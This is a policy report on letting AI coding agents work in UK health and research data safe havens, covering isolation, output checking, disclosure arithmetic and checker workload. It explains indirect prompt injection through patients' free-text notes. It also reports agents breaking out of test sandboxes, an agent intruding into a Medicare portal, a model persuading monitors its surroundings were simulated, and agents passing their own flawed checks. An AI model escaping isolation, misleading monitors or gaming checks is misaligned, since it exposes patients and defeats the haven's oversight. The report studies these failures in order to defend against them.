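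Renting a commercial model gives the supplier a larger role. The Ministry of Justice approves several cloud coding assistants for use with its code and data, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code (through Microsoft's cloud). *Keeping data safe*, guidance from the environment department, Defra, is stricter and lets staff put personal data only into specific AI tools, with approval. Neither department is a haven, but a haven that wanted a stronger model than it could run itself would have to make a similar choice.

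The contract determines what happens to a prompt after it reaches the model's provider. According to the University of Oxford's advice on research tools, OpenAI does not by default train on data sent through its programming interface, but it keeps the data for 30 days to monitor for abuse. Highly sensitive projects can arrange for OpenAI to keep no data. A haven should insist on that arrangement and on servers in the UK.

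Such a contract can make the transfer lawful by treating the supplier's servers as part of the haven, but it doesn't let a checker see what the agent sends. The haven also has to trust the supplier's staff and settings, which it can't inspect very closely. This may be acceptable for a small survey extract, but it would be harder to defend for national GP records, which the NHS has promised to keep inside havens.

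### OpenSAFELY and the remote agent

OpenSAFELY, a haven for English GP records, is the best existing model for remote agents, although it was built for people. The Bennett Institute at Oxford provides the software, and NHS England is the data controller. Researchers who use it never see the records they analyse. The study of falls would proceed as follows.

1. The epidemiologist downloads dummy data with the same structure as the real records. On her own computer, she writes a query that defines who took the drug and who fell, in a language called ehrQL.
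2. She writes the statistical analysis in R, Python or Stata and tests everything on the dummy data. Each time she changes the code, OpenSAFELY automatically checks in public that it runs.
3. Once her project has approval, she submits the code. OpenSAFELY packs it into a container, a bundle that holds the code and the software it needs, and runs it in the data centre of a company that already stores the GP records. A public log shows who asked for the run, what it did and when.
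4. She looks at the resulting tables and error logs through a secure viewer and checks them for disclosure herself.
5. She asks to release the tables she needs. At least two trained people review each file, and most requests have taken them less than seven days.

An agent could do nearly all of the first two steps, even if it runs on a cloud model. It can run and repair its code hundreds of times in an afternoon without taking up haven staff's time. OpenSAFELY also publishes researchers' code no later than 12 months after it has run on real records, so an agent could look up how earlier projects defined a fall.

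Publishing the code also helps other people check the agent's work. If an agent had tried 300 diagnoses, for example, the code would show it. The Bennett Institute (2026) describes CodeBot, an AI tool that looks for differences between the analysis in a paper and the analysis in its code, such as an adjustment the paper never mentions. Its developers tested a prototype on OpenSAFELY projects and report that it performs well.

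The difficulties start at the fourth step. The first run on real records may return an error or a table with almost nobody in it. The epidemiologist can see this in the viewer straight away, but her agent can't because it is outside the safe haven. If she copied the number of patients from the screen into a prompt, she would be releasing a result that nobody had checked. If the agent waited for official release every time and each release took three days, twenty rounds of corrections would take two months.

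She would have to find the fault herself and describe it to the agent without giving figures, for example by telling it to look again at how it selects prescriptions. That is slow, but it keeps a person involved at the stage where agents make mistakes that still produce plausible results. Another solution is to have a stronger model outside the haven write the original code, and a small model inside read the error logs and suggest repairs.

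*ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system already used in the NHS that goes further and returns no results to the agent at all. Staff in Nottinghamshire use it to ask questions about their patients in plain English. A cloud model searches a list of 16,452 medical concepts and writes a query such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide". The NHS platform turns this into database code, runs it behind a firewall and shows the answer only to the user. The agent gets a link to pass on but can't open it. In the trial, 128 staff from 15 practices with 148,319 patients held 354 conversations with the system.

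Boyle and colleagues took 82 questions from real use and compared the agent's lists of patients with the correct lists. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a list leaves out correct patients or includes wrong ones. Asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, the best version scored 0.75. A version without a separate agent for searching the concepts scored 0.12, because long lists of search results filled up its prompts. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

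The users of ClinQueryAgent are clinical and NHS staff looking at their own patients, so nobody needs to check results before they see them. Results for a researcher would need to be checked first. An agent that gets no results can't notice that its query found nobody, and it can't do a study in which each step depends on the last. The firewall also doesn't protect what users type, so if a doctor puts a patient's name into a question, the name goes to the cloud with the rest of the prompt.

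### What havens currently allow

UK LLC's policy of 21 May 2026 is among the strictest. Researchers may use AI methods inside the haven that are scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and safe from disclosure. But they may not bring in any pre-trained or partly trained model, or take any model out, "under any circumstances". Language models are pre-trained, so this rules out both an agent that runs inside the haven and a local coding assistant that a researcher supplies.

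The policy that UK LLC (2025) published in December was looser. It let researchers apply to bring in a pre-trained model if they named it, linked to its source and explained its use. It already banned taking models out, because a model trained on participants' records can retain information about them. UK LLC cites possible public concern about data security, disclosure and biased results as the reason for the newer policy, but says it will "likely broaden" what it allows in. Andy Boyd of UK LLC is also one of the researchers who called on havens to offer local models, so the ban on bringing models in may not last long.

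The two halves of the policy deal with different risks. An open-weight model contains none of the haven's data when it arrives, and it can't carry any out if it never leaves. UK LLC could therefore install one tested model for everybody and keep the export ban as it is. Its staff would then also not have to judge a new model with each application.

OpenSAFELY restricts methods rather than files. Its *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated in October 2025, bars study code from using language models, or even random forests (a much older prediction method), without written permission. The reasons include the cost of computing, privacy, the difficulty of checking outputs, and the support of patients and GPs. The policy has no rule about who or what writes the code, so an ordinary regression that an agent wrote against dummy data seems to be allowed, as long as an approved researcher submits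 it.

Some havens are more open to models. Under University of Dundee's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, staff test a researcher's model for disclosure risk, and the haven may refuse it. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson report in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* that a risk framework they developed in workshops with researchers, data owners and the public made it possible to develop and deploy models in a haven. Both documents mainly concern models trained on the haven's data rather than coding agents. The Lancashire hospital trust's experiment with database agents is the clearest example of a UK haven running a local language model to do a coding agent's work.

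*Generative AI Tools for Quantitative Research*, a guide from the National Centre for Research Methods, recommends locally run open-weight models for sensitive data, including in havens. But a researcher who followed this advice at UK LLC would break its policy.

### Limiting what a resident agent can touch

A haven that treats a resident agent as an untrusted user can start by applying least privilege, the standard security principle that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. The *Appendix* on agents in the guide for US government statisticians calls this the main control for people who can't redesign the system. The epidemiologist's agent needs to read her extract and write to one folder. It doesn't need other projects' files or a network connection beyond the model server. Only she should be able to file a release request.

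The haven should also separate projects on the model server as strictly as it separates their files. If forty projects share the server, its logs and temporary memory may contain fragments of all forty extracts, and a fault could expose one project's patient data to another.

Access rules alone can't stop an agent from putting a record it is allowed to read somewhere the record shouldn't be. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding rules about where data may flow. A haven could then let patients' rows contribute to a count but keep them out of any file meant for release. The Columbia University team enforced such rules inside five database systems with almost no loss of speed. When they asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether queries broke a trivial rule about averages, the models achieved an F1 score of only 0.4. Newer models may do better, but a fixed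 rule in the database is still the safer choice. However, such a rule covers only the database, and statisticians do much of their work in R or Python after the data have left it.

A disposable workspace also limits damage. The haven gives the agent a fresh copy of its working environment and deletes it at the end, keeping only the code, the log and the draft outputs. If the agent overwrites a file or installs something harmful, staff can go back to a clean copy. Deleting the workspace also keeps forgotten copies of records and bad examples from building up. Bad examples matter because agents in Vaid's experiments cheated less when they started afresh than when they carried on in the same conversation.

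Copying takes time, and an agent may make a separate copy of its workspace for every version of an analysis. Ang and colleagues needed 11.21 seconds to save a two-gigabyte workspace with ordinary containers and 0.066 seconds with their own method, which shares the unchanged files. At those speeds, saving 300 versions would take about 56 minutes with containers and 20 seconds with their method. None of the five existing databases they tested could complete a benchmark of rapid copying. Slow database copying should matter less in a haven, where most analyses only read the records and one protected copy can serve all the workspaces. However, deleting a workspace can't undo a disclosure, so the outgoing route still needs its own controls.

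The log has to remain available after the workspace is deleted. It should record every command, file and prompt, in a place where the agent can't edit it. It will contain patient data, so it needs the same protection as the extract. A person or an automated system also has to act on it while the agent is working, because reading it afterwards can't prevent a mistake. The *Appendix* recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences, but warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. The epidemiologist's agent might need approval to open a new table, but not to rerun a regression.

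### Instructions hidden in the data

A language model receives its instructions and a patient's notes as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate them. The agent may therefore follow a sentence in the notes that looks like an instruction, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection. A statistics package doesn't carry this risk because it treats the notes as data whatever they contain.

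Text in the data could mislead the agent by accident. For example, a hospital letter might tell a GP to disregard an earlier entry and use the attached list, and an agent reading it could drop valid records. Patients and survey participants could also plant instructions deliberately in online forms or free-text answers. Variable descriptions, files from other researchers and messages from other agents can carry such text too.

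The hidden text can't make the agent send records out of the haven if there is no outside connection, and an attacker would rarely know which project would read it. But it might still make the agent open files it doesn't need, spoil the analysis or put identifying details in a table it recommends for release. A haven can remove most of the opportunity for such attacks by leaving free text out of the extract, as UK Biobank already does for privacy reasons. If a project needs the notes, one agent with no other tools could turn them into fixed categories, such as "fall" or "no fall", and a second agent could analyse only those categories. A remote agent that works from dummy data never reads the notes.

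### Agents that reached outside systems

These precautions depend on the haven's staff being right about what an agent can reach from inside it. In several cases in 2026, developers were wrong about what their own agents could reach.

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew about the mistake until Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July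 had not noticed anything.

Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The environment had no open route out that staff could have found in advance.

The Australian case is closer to the work done in a haven. In June an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' individual records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions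 of agent runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. Agency staff first saw the email the next day. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

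The agents' behaviour may be less common in ordinary research, because Anthropic's models were under instructions to break into something and all the agents lacked some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use. But the Medicare agent was working on the kind of research question a health economist might bring to a haven. The safeguards that Anthropic believes would have blocked its models come with Anthropic's own products, so a haven that downloads an open-weight model has to supply its own.

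Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. That is a reason for havens to isolate agents, and to avoid isolation that depends on one setting. A human researcher usually gives up when a website won't load. Anthropic's models worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run, less than the epidemiologist's weekend, and an agent that persistent is much more likely than a person to find a connection somebody forgot to close.

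The agent's machine should have no physical route to the internet where possible. If a route has to exist, as it does in a rented cloud, two separate barriers should block it, and no single mistake should be able to open both. Staff should also test the barriers from the agent's side. They could run a simple program in the workspace that tries to connect to the outside before each session and every few minutes after that, and shuts the agent down if it succeeds. These measures would not reliably stop an agent that found an unknown flaw, but having fewer connections and less installed software would give it fewer places to look for one.

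Automatic monitoring would add some protection, provided it responds to the agent's actions rather than its explanations. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they missed the most serious of the incidents because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. In a haven, an attempt to open an outside connection should stop the session whatever reason the agent gives.

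Remote designs have their own weak point in the code the haven runs for outside agents. The Medicare portal, like a haven running such code, was meant to give outsiders statistics without giving them the underlying data. OpenSAFELY keeps strangers' agents out by accepting code only from approved users with approved projects, but an approved researcher might still submit a thousand lines that her agent wrote and she only skimmed. The haven should run that code with no network connection and no permission to change the records, as it would a stranger's code.

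## What output checking catches and what it misses

If a haven's isolation holds, an agent's files can leave only through the airlock, and output checking is the last control before publication. UK havens developed their checks for tables and regressions that trained people had chosen. An agent's release request may contain many other kinds of file, and the checker may be the first person to read some of them.

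### How a checker works through a request

Suppose the epidemiologist asks to release three results that her agent prepared over the weekend: a table of falls by age band, the average hospital stay in each district, and a regression that estimates the drug's effect on falls. Two members of staff typically check each request, according to the *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) from SACRO, a UK project to automate part of the checking. SACRO also produced a manual for checkers, *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023).

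The checker first classifies each result by type. Ritchie calls counts and averages "unsafe", meaning that somebody has to check every one. Regression coefficients are "safe" because each one combines so many people's values that a reader can't normally recover any individual value. The checker can pass these coefficients after a few formal checks, without knowing anything about the data. Safe Researcher Training (2025), the course material for researchers, uses the milder terms "high review" and "low review".

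The checker then looks at how many people are behind each figure. An average stay of nine days might describe 400 patients or two, so the researcher has to supply the underlying counts. The lowest threshold with a clear statistical justification is three people, because if a figure covers only two, either of them can use their own value to work out the other's. Most organisations set the threshold at 5 or 10 to leave a margin for error.

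A table can also reveal information about individuals in a large group if all its members have something in common. If a table showed that all 30 residents of a care home who took the drug had fallen, anyone who knew one of them would learn that she had fallen. Checkers call this class disclosure, and they look for it wherever a cell contains nobody or everybody. Some zeros are harmless because readers would expect them, as in Ritchie's example of a table in which no patient over 80 has a living parent.

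For totals and averages, the checker also considers dominance, which means that one or two people account for most of the figure. There are two common tests. With the values in order from the largest, $x_1$, to the smallest, $x_N$, a result passes if

$$\frac{x_3 + \dots + x_N}{x_1} > p \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{x_1 + x_2}{x_1 + \dots + x_N} < k.$$

The first test stops the person with the second-largest value from subtracting it from the total to get a close estimate of the largest. The second limits the combined share of the two largest values. In Ritchie's example of 20 sums of money, the largest are £2,301 and £624, and the other 18 add up to £300. With $p$ at 10% and $k$ at 90%, the figure passes the first test at about 13% but narrowly fails the second. The checker can't see any of this in a published average, so the researcher has to supply the calculation. In practice, dominance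 is mostly a problem with business data.

Checkers can release a result that meets the rules. If a result breaks a rule, the checker first asks whether the researcher really needs it, and only then assesses whether it is disclosive. Ritchie advises checkers to presume that a result is harmless unless they can describe a plausible chain of events that would expose someone, because otherwise they could keep inventing unlikely dangers. But plausibility depends on how much effort an outsider would need, and agents that can search the web have reduced that effort.

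### Fixed rules and rules of thumb

Thresholds differ between havens. Those below come from UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, NHS Digital's *Output your results* (which covers NHS England's haven), OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* and HIC's *Introduction* (from the Dundee haven).

| Haven | Smallest count that may leave | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| UK LLC | 10 | Zeros may not leave either |
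| NHS England | 10 | Researchers round larger counts to the nearest 5 |
| OpenSAFELY | 8 | Researchers should round all counts |
| Dundee | 5 | Support staff pass complex cases to specialists |

All four would stop the table with two men over ninety-five in a small rural district. Hiding only that cell would not be enough, because if the table gave a total of 60 falls and the other cells added up to 58, a reader could work out that the hidden number was 2. UK LLC therefore expects researchers to hide at least two cells in most cases, and lists faulty masking among its most common reasons for rejecting a request.

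Under a rules-based system, nobody can override the threshold. Such a system is consistent and easy to explain, but it blocks some harmless results and lets through some harmful ones, such as the table about the care home. Principles-based checking treats the threshold as a rule of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception if the result is not disclosive, the detail is important to her work, and she rarely makes such requests. The checker can also refuse a result that meets the threshold, for example if the patients would be unusually easy to recognise.

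According to *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, all the major UK havens in social science and public health use principles-based checking, except in Northern Ireland. England's Department for Education allows exceptions to its thresholds only when the result is vital to the research. Principles-based checking takes longer and requires specialist training, as the Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) acknowledges, but researchers get more use out of the data.

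Exceptions stay rare partly because arguing for one is tedious. An agent could write a fluent justification for every small cell in forty tables within a minute, and the checker would have to read them all. A sensible compromise would be to apply the threshold as a fixed minimum to anything an agent has selected, and to consider an exception only if the supervising researcher argues for it herself. The checker should keep the power to refuse results that meet the threshold, since checking counts would not have revealed the problem with the care home.

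### Two tables that expose one patient

Suppose another project in the haven studies a rare liver disease in one town. Its first table covers 14 patients aged 40 to 65, who were admitted to hospital three times each on average. A later table covers 13 patients aged 40 to 64, with an average of two admissions. Both pass a threshold of 10. But if everything else about the two groups is the same, the difference between them is one 65-year-old, and a reader can work out how often that person went into hospital:

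$$(14 \times 3) - (13 \times 2) = 16.$$

This is called differencing. NHS England's rounding rule makes it harder, because 14 and 13 both become 15 and the tables no longer appear to differ by one person. But the rule doesn't fully protect the averages. A reader who guessed that only one patient had dropped out could still work out that this person had between 16 and 19 admissions. The checker would need to round the averages too, or refuse the second table.

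To catch differencing, a checker has to know which results have already been released. Ritchie advises checkers to look at earlier releases only if they suspect that a researcher has taken out several near-identical results. He sees little evidence on whether differencing is a real problem in research. He expects it mainly within a single project, because different researchers select and group their patients so differently that their tables seldom match closely enough to subtract one from another.

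That advice is reasonable for people who release a few final tables, but less so for agents. Forty versions of a table make 780 pairs, and a checker who reads the tables one at a time compares none of them. Remote agents are a particular worry because they get a result each time they correct their code. An agent might receive a count of 14, notice that one patient has an impossible date of birth, exclude that patient and receive a count of 13, which would isolate the patient even though the agent was only fixing a mistake.

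Agents may also weaken the protection between projects. According to OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes*, the haven at first recommended rounding only where it saw a specific risk. As the number of projects grew, their patient groups overlapped more and the risk became harder to judge, so it now recommends rounding every count. If many researchers used the same model, their agents might also define patient groups in nearly the same way, which would make it easier to subtract one project's table from another's.

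The epidemiologist can avoid much of this by fixing her age bands before the agent starts and releasing one final set of tables. Ritchie prefers merging categories to hiding cells because a researcher who has rethought her categories will probably use them in every table. Rerunning the same code later can also cause trouble. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* warns that patients move and doctors add to old records, so the new counts may differ slightly from the published ones. The haven may then refuse to release them.

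### Code, logs and written summaries

Researchers will often want to release an agent's code too. ONS, which runs a library of shared code inside its haven, does not allow any data in the code or its comments. It gives "John Doe returned" as an example of a comment that breaks this rule.

An agent could break this rule while working carefully. If one patient's date of birth is wrong, the agent might add a line to its script that corrects the date for that patient's code number, with a comment explaining the change. The line helps others reproduce the analysis, but it also puts part of a medical record into a file meant for publication. A checker who skims 2,000 lines of code could easily miss it.

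Some file formats contain data that a checker can't see. *Requesting data out of the TRE*, from Genes & Health, a genetic study of British Bangladeshi and Pakistani volunteers, warns that notebooks, which combine code with its results, can include images stored as unreadable text. Genes & Health rejects requests that contain them. It also rejects R data files because staff can't review them. A regression saved in that format normally includes the records behind it. Some image formats also store the exact value of every point in a chart. Havens should ask for plain text, simple tables and ordinary pictures.

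The agent's log is more dangerous still because it contains patient data. OpenSAFELY releases even ordinary error logs only in exceptional circumstances, and the researcher must first make a copy and delete any unneeded data from it. A full agent log would be far longer, too long to clean by hand. The haven can keep the log inside, where an approved reviewer could read it if a journal wanted to know how the agent reached its result.

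Written summaries are awkward to check. UK LLC applies its threshold to text as well as tables, but a sentence has no cells to count. "All but two of the patients recovered" describes a group of two without using a numeral. An agent might also explain an outlier by mentioning a 101-year-old woman with nine admissions. The haven could require every figure in a summary to come from a table that has already passed checking, and ask the researcher to remove any description of an individual.

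### Trained models

If the epidemiologist asks which patients are most likely to fall, her agent might train a model to predict falls and suggest releasing it for hospitals to use. Outsiders may be able to extract information from the model about the people whose records trained it. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), based on the GRAIMATTER project, found that a person can't judge a model's safety by looking at it, because even simple models are usually too big to read.

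Some models contain the records they were trained on. A model that predicts a patient's outcome by looking up the most similar past patients has to store those patients' details. Other models retain traces that are harder to find, and the most common test for these is membership inference. The University of Dundee explains that most models give more confident answers about records from their training data than about new ones. If someone entered a neighbour's details into a model trained on a dementia clinic's records, an unusually confident answer would suggest that the neighbour had attended the clinic.

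Haven staff can try this attack before they release a model. GRAIMATTER recommends that they withhold some of the data from the research team. They then run the model on records used to train it and on the withheld records. If the attack can tell the two groups apart better than chance, the model is leaking information about which records were in its training data.

The project's other recommendations cover the whole life of a model. Researchers should discuss the risks with staff when they apply for access, and train the model with software that restricts risky settings. Some models may never be safe to release. If a haven releases a model and relies on limiting how many queries people can make, an outside party should test those limits. Havens should also consider whether a model counts as personal data, list it on their public registers, and charge for the extra checking.

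*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes 28 recommendations and assigns each to a role, such as researcher or haven operator. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. The Eastern England SDE (2026) now checks a model's settings during development and runs simulated attacks on the finished model. Its output checkers use both results to decide whether to release the model.

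A failed attack is weaker evidence that a model is safe than it sounds. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. For a model trained on 1,000 records, the test will flag one on average even if nothing leaks, and three or more about 8% of the time. Staff would therefore struggle to tell a model that exposed two patients from one that exposed nobody. The European Data Protection Board's July 2026 draft guidelines require the risk to be insignificant for every individual, and an average over many records can't establish that. Brännvall and colleagues want havens to know the smallest leak a test can detect before they rely on its result.

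An agent complicates these safeguards if it decides to train a model that the application didn't mention. The held-back records protect patients only if the agent can't access them. Havens could allow model training only where the approved project includes it. They could also keep the finished model inside and let outsiders send it questions, as Hotchkiss and colleagues have made possible at Dementias Platform UK. The haven can withdraw such a service if someone finds a leak, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. For models trained by agents, UK LLC's export ban seems the safer default.

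### The assumption of an honest user

Ritchie writes that output checking "does not consider 'bad hat' actors". Checkers expect disclosive results to come from mistakes or poor statistics. They probably couldn't detect deliberate falsification, and "safe people" screening should already have excluded anyone who would attempt it. Havens can't rely on output checking to stop deliberate concealment by a person or an agent.

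Good statistical practice usually protects confidentiality, because a cell with two people in it supports no useful conclusion and a competent researcher drops it. An agent told to be thorough may break its results down by every variable it has and leave the small cells in, even if it is concealing nothing.

Even the "safe" label for regressions depends on who runs them. If a regression compares hospital stays for patients over 100 with those for everyone else, and only one patient is over 100, its two coefficients add up to exactly that patient's stay. Ritchie regards such an accident as too unlikely to worry about, and remarks that a genuine researcher would have to be "both extraordinarily incompetent and energetic" to break the best-practice rules for regressions. But an agent can run hundreds of regressions in a weekend, and a single careless one could disclose a patient's data. The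 formal checks that a busy checker might skip for a person are therefore worth doing every time for an agent.

Checkers also depend on what the requester tells them. UK LLC's threshold is ten people, but a cell showing 12 admissions might describe only two patients, each admitted six times. A trained researcher should notice the difference. An agent that had confused admissions with patients in the table would probably repeat the mistake in its note to the checker.

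An agent's assurance that it has checked its own work adds little. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote software to verify the answers of other programs. In every faulty case it reports, the work had passed the agent's own checks, and independent reviews and tests found the fault. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agents had made honest errors or gamed the checks. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) proposes treating a research agent's transcript, explanations and claims of completion as untrusted, and relying on records that the agent can't rewrite. In a haven, this would mean having the haven's own software count the patients behind each table cell directly from the data.

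How far the assumption holds depends on the supervising researcher. In assisted use, she has training and has seen every step, so the checker can treat her request much like any other. When a resident agent has chosen the tables, the assumption holds only if she reads them properly before requesting their release. When a remote agent submits its own requests, no trained person reviews them before the checker, who then has to catch mistakes that a researcher would normally have removed.

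### Are outputs the lowest risk?

According to SACRO's consensus statement, outputs pose the lowest risk to confidentiality of all the Five Safes. There is good reason to think so, since most research results summarise many people, and a reader needs outside knowledge to learn anything about one of them. Ritchie thinks that even a low count will probably not expose anyone, and that havens block low counts mainly because they lack time to investigate each one.

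Outputs are low-risk partly because of the other four controls. Trained people choose the results, and an approved project limits how many they need. If the haven has removed rare details from the data, those details can't turn up in a table. A secure setting lets nothing leave except through the check. If admitting an agent weakens the "safe people" control, the output check has to be stricter.

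The UK Biobank leak, in which participants' records left the platform as though they were results, is an extreme example. Those files were not research outputs, as a defender of the consensus statement could point out, but the platform could not distinguish them from outputs without a check.

The low ranking therefore seems right for a modest number of final tables that a trained researcher has read. It doesn't apply to agents' logs, unreviewed code, trained models, or a long series of nearly identical counts. A haven that admits an agent as an untrusted user should limit what the agent can send to the airlock as well as check what arrives.

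## Whether human checkers can keep up with agents

How tightly a haven has to limit its agents depends on how much its staff can check. In 2023 SACRO found that checking one output should take only minutes. Researchers at some havens could still wait ten days because of the volume of requests. At OpenSAFELY, most requests took less than a week.

A ten-day wait for a check that takes a few minutes suggests that those havens had little spare capacity even when people made all the requests. Checkers spent most of their effort on ordinary results, and exceptions came up anywhere from most weeks to once every few weeks. Agents could therefore overwhelm the checkers just by submitting many ordinary tables.

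### A haven with four checkers

A simple model with made-up but plausible numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Each output takes 20 staff-minutes, or ten for each of two checkers, and each checker has 360 minutes a day for the work. Four checkers can then clear

$$\frac{4 \times 360}{20} = 72 \text{ outputs a day}.$$

The haven has 20 active researchers. If each sends three outputs a day, 60 arrive and the staff can check them all. If agents let each researcher send 30, 600 arrive and the backlog grows by 528 a day. The wait for a check would exceed ten working days during the second day. By the end of the first week, 2,640 outputs would be waiting, and the four checkers would need more than seven weeks to clear them even if nobody sent anything else.

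| Outputs per researcher per day | Outputs arriving per day | Checkers needed | Backlog of a four-person team after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 12 | 640 |
| 30 | 600 | 34 | 2,640 |

The team starts to fall behind at only four outputs per researcher, which agents could reach without being especially productive. The haven could hire 30 more checkers, but it would have to fund and train them first. The existing staff could also work faster, but each checker would have only 72 seconds per output if the team were to clear 600 a day. That may be long enough to spot a cell with two people in it, but probably not to notice that an output shows all 30 residents of a care home had fallen.

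Hiring more checkers would shorten the queue, but more disclosive results would still be released. If 1% of outputs are disclosive and each of two checkers independently misses one in ten of those, 1% of the disclosive outputs will get past both. Over 250 working days, a haven that checks 60 outputs a day would release one or two disclosive results a year. At 600 a day it would release 15, even with 34 checkers who never rushed. The true figure could be higher, because a second checker may relax after seeing that a colleague has approved the file. SACRO recommends that havens monitor their error rates, for example by recording how often the first checker stops an output, and a haven should know its error rate before it admits agents.

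### Comparing each output with the others

These estimates cover only the time it takes to read each output separately. To rule out differencing, a checker also has to compare outputs with one another, and $n$ outputs make

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Twenty outputs make 190 pairs, which a patient person could look through. Two thousand make 1,999,000, and at one second per pair a single checker would need about 92 working days.

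Most of those pairs are harmless because the tables describe different groups of patients. If the 2,000 outputs came from 20 projects with 100 each, staff who compared only outputs from the same project would have 99,000 pairs to check. Ritchie's view that differencing is mainly a risk within projects supports this shortcut.

Larger combinations matter too. Someone could subtract two district tables from a regional total to expose a patient in a third district. 2,000 outputs make about 1.3 billion sets of three, which no team could check by eye. Releasing fewer outputs helps a great deal, since halving the number of outputs cuts the number of pairs by about three-quarters.

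### Analyses and release requests

The forecast of 600 outputs a day may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers try to release most of what their agents produce. The checkers' workload depends on the number of outputs researchers ask to release, not the number of analyses agents run. If an agent ran thousands of analyses inside the haven and its supervising researcher asked to release one table, the checkers would spend 20 minutes on it, the same as if she had produced it by hand.

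In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential describes an extreme case in which a team trained a large AI model on patients' records in NHS England's haven. The group says the team had not asked for any outputs to be checked by the time its project was paused for breaking the rules, so all that computing had made no work for the checkers. medConfidential argues that developers can do their safety testing inside a haven too, and release only what they learn, such as which patients benefit most from a drug. It also asks what the team's public claims of success were based on if no checked results had left. An airlock can't stop people from talking about what they have seen on the screen.

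The argument works well for resident agents. The epidemiologist's agent can test 300 versions of the falls analysis over a weekend, and she can pick the three tables her paper needs. But this depends on her being selective, which agents make harder. Another table takes her almost no effort to produce, so she may be tempted to add dozens to an appendix in case a journal's reviewers ask for them. Agents may also speed up whole studies. If each researcher finished three studies in the time that one used to take, and released the same number of tables from each, the haven would receive 180 outputs a day instead of 60, which is two and a half times what the four checkers can handle.

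The argument fails for remote agents, because every result they learn from has to leave the haven. If 20 remote agents each need 30 results to finish a job, and each waits for one result before asking for the next, the queue can never exceed 20 outputs. But the checkers can give each agent only 3.6 results a day, so the job takes more than eight working days, whereas a resident agent might finish it in an afternoon. The agents could save time by each submitting 30 versions of their code at once and keeping the best, but the queue would then reach 600 outputs.

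These intermediate results also carry a higher risk of differencing than final ones. Havens can avoid both problems by showing intermediate results only to the supervising researcher, as OpenSAFELY does.

Human checkers can therefore probably keep up with resident agents if researchers choose carefully what to release, but they can't keep up with remote agents that need an answer at every step.

### UK Biobank without an airlock

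UK Biobank faced the capacity problem before agents contributed much to it. In February 2026, two months before it discovered participants' data on sale, it invited bids for software to check outgoing files. Its notice, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), called manual checking "neither desirable nor feasible" at UK Biobank's scale. Researchers had published more than 20,000 papers using its data, including 5,000 in the previous year. The notice added that human review of large outputs was expensive and still not failsafe.

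In its oversight report, UK Biobank estimated that a manual airlock would need more than 80 full-time staff. It did not explain how it got this number, which looks high if the staff would check only published results. Under the four-checker model's assumptions and with 220 working days a year, 80 people could check about 317,000 outputs a year, or 63 for each of the year's papers. But researchers probably take out many results they never publish, and some genetic results fill very large files that would take much longer than 20 minutes to check.

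Even 317,000 outputs a year would allow only about 11 for each of the 28,582 researchers UK Biobank emailed when it closed its platform. A researcher with an agent could produce that many in a morning. The staff would cost £3.2 million a year, assuming £40,000 each, whereas UK Biobank valued the contract for its decision software at £2 million, with an initial term of three years.

After the leak, UK Biobank had to plan for manual checks because the software was not ready and the platform could not reopen without some check on downloads. In *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), chief executive Rory Collins told researchers that the platform would reopen in phases from September. They would not be able to download results at first. Manual checks with "only limited capacity" would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. The more detailed schedule in the oversight report puts completion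 of the decision software between April and June 2027.

When UK Biobank closed the platform in April, it expected to reopen it in early May. Researchers complained about thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded milestones, and UK Biobank later extended every project by six months. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, access depended on outside experts finding the platform secure, approval from the government bodies that supply health data, and each project and institution meeting its obligations. In mid-September researchers were still asking when they could get back in.

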